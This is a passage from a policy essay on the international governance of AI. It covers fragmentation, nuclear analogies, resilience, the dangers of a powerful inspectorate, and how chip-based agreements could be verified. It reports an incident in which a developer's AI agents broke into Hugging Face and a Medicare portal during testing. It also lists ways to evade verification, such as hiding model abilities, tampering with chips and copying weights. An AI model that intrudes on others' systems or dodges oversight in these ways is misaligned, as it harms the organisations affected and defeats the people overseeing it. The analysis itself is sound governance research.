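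When there are several regulators, companies and governments can look for the most lenient one, a practice called forum shopping. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal version of the study by Cihon and colleagues, concludes that forum shopping is sometimes useful. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines left deadlocked UN talks and negotiated their own treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers.

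Poorer countries may lose most from fragmentation, since they cannot afford to send experts to every meeting. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competition between American, Chinese and UN approaches narrows the choices of states with little capacity. However, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and described "different approaches, shared priorities". Shared priorities help, but they would not have alerted Australia to the Medicare intrusion.

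A register of serious incidents could help settle the matter if it recorded which bodies knew of the danger and which had the power to act. Cases in which one regulator caught what another had missed would support Ostrom's view. The Medicare case counts against it, because none of the existing bodies had a duty to warn the Australian government. But governments could add that duty to their existing agreements without creating a central agency.

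### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons mislead?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while businesses and individuals use AI for thousands of ordinary purposes. AI software is hard to detect and easy to copy, and private companies lead its development. Governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. Makrehchi thinks that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so fast.

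Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. Nuclear history contains failures as well as models to copy. One researcher in her review argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. If so, China is unlikely to accept an AI treaty that freezes an American lead. This lesson is about rivalry, so it does not depend on the technical differences between nuclear technology and AI.

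Advanced chips are a scarce ingredient of AI, so the claim that it has none is also too strong. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

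Belfield also describes a training run that might be possible by 2030, which would need tens of millions of today's advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. An enrichment plant can fit inside a mountain and needs little electricity, so a frontier data centre's size and power use could make it easier for inspectors to find than a secret centrifuge hall.

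Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power, but better algorithms weaken that assumption every year. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved annually, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years and 10^23 in ten. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold to catch equally capable models, until it covered universities and small companies. Chips also emit no radiation for detectors to pick up, and counting them does nothing about a model whose weights are already public.

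AI may be easier to oversee because companies lead its development. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governments often break treaties without punishment, while a company has to obey the law wherever it does business. Even a country with no frontier developers can fine a foreign developer that does business there. This advantage would shrink if governments took over the most powerful projects, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

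Other critics accept a nuclear comparison, but with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is the right comparison for accidents with ordinary AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, because the damage from a careless power station falls mainly on the country that built it. Each government therefore has its own reason to regulate AI to prevent accidents.

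But Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe and led to an international convention. The Medicare intrusion was also an accident that crossed a border. The comparison with nuclear power therefore supports at least a duty to warn other countries.

How far the nuclear approach to oversight applies to AI will depend largely on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous model. If a few hundred ordinary chips were enough, an agency that counted chips would have little to inspect. If only the largest data centres could build one, the physical differences between chips and uranium would matter much less.

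### Resilience or restricted access?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should make society better at withstanding harm (resilience) and reject limits on who can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation). Such limits include chip export controls, licences for developers and bans on publishing a model's weights.

One argument is based on how little information an AI model has about its user. To trick an employee into revealing a password, a criminal might ask one model to summarise the employee's public profile and another to write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the email could equally be an advertisement. A model that refused such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

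Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions make defences brittle. When thousands of products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. If someone stole an approved model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would be unprepared. Restrictions would also limit full access to staff at a few companies, which would exclude most safety researchers. And as training became cheaper, governments would need ever harsher rules to keep models from spreading.

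The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares new AI tools with earlier software for finding security flaws. For years, such software has worked on a scale that people cannot match, and anyone can download it. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The essay accepts that limiting access to the newest models may help for a short time, but estimates that open models are only months behind.

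Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. If restrictions kept a new hacking ability from criminals for three months, a software company that fixed half its remaining flaws each month would have about 13% left when the criminals caught up. A hospital that fixed a tenth each month would still have 73%. Restrictions and resilience therefore work better together than alone, and the hospital needs more help than the software company. Anthropic's Project Glasswing took this approach by giving selected organisations early access to a powerful model for finding software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, power grids and small public agencies also need protection.

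The incidents of summer 2026, which came after both essays, support part of their argument. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Nobody had stolen or published the models involved, so tighter limits on access would have prevented neither incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible, which suggests a capable victim can sometimes protect the public better than the developer can. But Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion only months later.

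The same incidents count against another prediction. *AI as Normal Technology* expected AI agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. It also expected unreliable systems to fail in less important work before anyone trusted them with more important work. The agents at Hugging Face were effective enough to break into another company's servers. The harm happened during testing, when developers were supposed to discover such behaviour safely.

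Resilience can itself require international rules. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against engineered diseases by controlling the materials and equipment an attacker would need. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, but a rejected customer can try a supplier in a country without such checks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a biosecurity organisation's estimate that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research.

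Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting, early-warning systems and more international cooperation. They also favour competition between regulators and wider access to models, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Better records of attacks would show which approach protects people from a given danger. Researchers could measure how much successful attacks on hospitals rise after a new hacking ability becomes freely available, and how long they take to fall again. If they fell quickly, even among poorly defended organisations, that would be evidence for resilience. Even a short delay in access could help a great deal when there is no workable defence, as with a pathogen that spreads before anyone can make a vaccine.

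### The danger of a powerful inspector

An institution powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could cause one by becoming totalitarian. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He argued that past totalitarian governments changed course partly because leaders died and their successors had different views, and because people could see that life was better abroad. People under a world government would have no other country to compare theirs with, and better surveillance would help the government's leaders find opponents before they could organise. Nobody can test the 5% figure, but the mechanism is plausible.

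A less dramatic danger is that a powerful state or company captures a central institution and uses it for its own purposes. Cihon and colleagues note that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many bodies does not eliminate this danger, since rich companies and states can afford to lobby all of them.

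Inspections can also be used for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used a UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Governments had lent the commission most of its staff. After the scandal, the Security Council replaced it with one whose inspectors worked for the UN. Iran now expresses fears of similar spying through the IAEA.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that national governments will gradually gain power. If a state controls which AI models and research people may publish, it may claim the same authority over each dangerous digital technology that follows. But governments sometimes give up such powers. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

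The IAEA is good evidence that an international inspectorate need not become a tyranny. Since 1957 it has had no army, police force or power to tax, and Iran has been able to keep IAEA inspectors out of its bombed facilities. This weakness makes the IAEA harmless but also prevents it from enforcing its own rules, so a stronger AI agency would need other protections against abuse.

The danger of such an agency would depend largely on what it controlled. One that counted chips could leak secrets, but it could not stop anyone from using a computer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that refuse to exceed a limit on calculations or that stop working unless their owner renews a licence. Whoever controlled the licences could halt a reckless training run, but could also shut down a rival country's hospitals. An agency that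 owned the world's only superintelligent AI would be more dangerous still. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss an international monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

Several design choices could reduce these dangers:

- **Limit the subject.** Inspectors could monitor large data centres and advanced chips without collecting information about ordinary users.
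- **Hide the contents.** Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about its work.
- **Divide the authority.** If five governments held keys to a chip-licensing system and it took three to grant a licence, it would also take three to block one. If each had an independent 10% chance of coming under the control of someone who wanted to abuse the system, the chance that at least three would do so is about 0.9%.
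- **Set an expiry date.** A sunset clause ends an institution's powers unless governments renew them, which makes permanent abuse harder.

Each choice has a drawback. An auditor who cannot see what a chip is doing may miss a dangerous experiment, and three governments with keys might conspire. Sunset clauses can end good oversight as well as bad, as when New START expired with nothing to replace it. A better clause might let inspections continue during a renewal dispute while suspending the agency's power to shut anything down.

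These limits would also leave some dangers uncovered, such as the lone attackers in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Keeping power divided between states would not guarantee against tyranny either, because one state might gain a decisive lead in AI and impose its will on the rest. Both international oversight and its absence could therefore lead to concentrated power, and a narrow inspectorate could make a national AI monopoly less likely.

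Researchers could find some evidence about the danger in the records of existing inspectorates, by examining how often confidential data leaked, whether an agency's powers kept growing after a crisis, and whether governments managed to take those powers back. None of these agencies has controlled anything as powerful as advanced AI might become, so even a good record would be better evidence about chip inspectors than about an international monopoly.

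### Would national rules or one country's lead be enough?

International agreements would matter less if each country regulated its own developers well. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which became law. They add that existing laws in high-risk industries apply whether or not a company uses AI. National regulators can also act without waiting for a rival country's consent.

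Emery-Xu and colleagues think national rules work best for governing how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, most of the harm falls on Americans. National rules work less well for controlling the development and spread of dangerous models, because a less careful rival may get ahead and a published model can reach every country. National laws also tend to exempt the armed forces, where secrecy is greatest and competition may be strongest.

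Rules made by scientists have similar limits. In 1975, biologists who had paused their experiments combining DNA from different organisms met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety measures for this work. The measures shaped later standards because most researchers in the field wanted their colleagues' approval. A later Asilomar meeting on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that professional disapproval cannot restrain a developer who expects a fortune or a state that expects a military advantage.

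Another proposal is for one careful country, or a group of allies, to stay so far ahead in AI that nobody else can determine how fast it develops. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that it is more critical than ever for the United States and the West to keep control of AI's direction. Belfield suggests that the American government, its allies and companies could pool their largest training runs in one secure project and seek agreements with adversaries later. Such a lead might grow if the best AI systems helped develop their successors.

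The history of nuclear weapons gives little reason for confidence in this plan. In 1945 the United States had a monopoly on them, a bigger lead than any AI company has today, and it lasted four years. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. In a study of the episode that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, key AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see no reason to assume that the first country with transformative AI would be as restrained as the United States was with its nuclear monopoly.

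Under a compromise called NPT+, a few leading states would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading further, agree on norms for its use, and share the benefits with everyone else. For instance, other countries could use a powerful model over the internet without receiving its weights. NPT+ would need much less inspection than limiting the leading states themselves, but it would permanently divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't.

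NPT+ would be safest if the gains from more advanced AI eventually levelled off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another hundred warheads added little to either country's security, so both could safely accept limits. If each new generation of AI kept offering a large military advantage, the members of the club would keep taking risks to stay ahead of each other.

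If one country held a lead of several years and demonstrably used it for safety work, that would be strong evidence that one country could manage the danger alone. The leading American companies are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese developers, and their longest known pauses have lasted weeks. Governments already know from experience that national rules can work for harms that stay inside one country.

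### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

Many people who prefer national action also believe that a rival could secretly break any AI agreement. The strongest historical support for this view comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The major powers did ban biological weapons, but they already had nuclear ones, and the ban had no inspections. The Soviet Union then broke it on a large scale.

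A possible exception is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It banned production and flight tests, and each side admitted the other's inspectors. But both countries still had long-range missiles and weapons on aircraft and submarines, so the treaty also fits the rule that great powers give up what they can replace. Advanced AI has no obvious comparable substitute.

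Inspections must also be quick enough for governments to respond. Suppose a banned training run takes 90 days, inspectors receive reports every 30 days, and they need another 20 days to confirm a suspicion. Other governments could have as few as 40 days to stop the run. After finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the IAEA's Board waited until September 2026 to refer it to the Security Council, so faster inspections would achieve little without faster decisions. A 1946 US government report that shaped the Baruch Plan concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security" from atomic weapons, largely because of national rivalries.

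Supporters of AI agreements reply that inspectors do not have to check everything. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, which Hatz summarises, that the difficulties might be no worse than those inspectors have already overcome, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner, and checking a random sample.

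Sampling can work well on registered chips. If a company declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the inspector learns nothing about chips that were never registered. The IAEA had the same problem with undeclared work in Iraq before 1991. The register would therefore need to start at the few factories that make the chips, and it would still miss chips sold before it began.

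The methods are at different stages:

| What inspectors would check | State of the methods | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Location of large data centres | Satellite images and power use can already reveal many | Spread the chips over smaller sites |
| Ownership of advanced chips | Registers and audits use familiar techniques, but no worldwide register exists | Use chips that nobody registered |
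| Whether chips are training a large model | Researchers have proposed methods, with no public trial between rival states | Falsify records or disguise the work |
| Limits built into chips | Need more engineering | Tamper with the hardware |
| Abilities of a finished model | Tests exist but can miss abilities | Hide an ability or add it later |
| Number of copies of a model | No reliable method | Copy the weights |

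Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour a worldwide ability to pause AI training, admit that not all of their proposed mechanisms are ready, especially the changes to hardware. They also accept that better algorithms will make any fixed computing limit outdated, and suggest that experts revise it regularly. A treaty would have to let the experts do this without countries ratifying it again, or its limits could be obsolete before they took effect.

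The claim that nobody can verify AI agreements is too broad. A promise not to build a data centre above a certain size seems checkable with methods close to those inspectors already use, unlike a promise never to develop an AI that can design pathogens. Agreements to report large training runs or keep test networks off the internet fall in between, and inspectors might be able to check them if the host gave them enough access.

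Governments don't need a treaty to test whether inspectors could detect a hidden AI training run. One team would try to hide a large run in a working data centre, and another would try to detect it in time, using only the access that a treaty would allow. Allies could begin such trials at once. A trial in American and Chinese data centres would be much harder to arrange, but it would show whether either government was willing to let the other's inspectors in.
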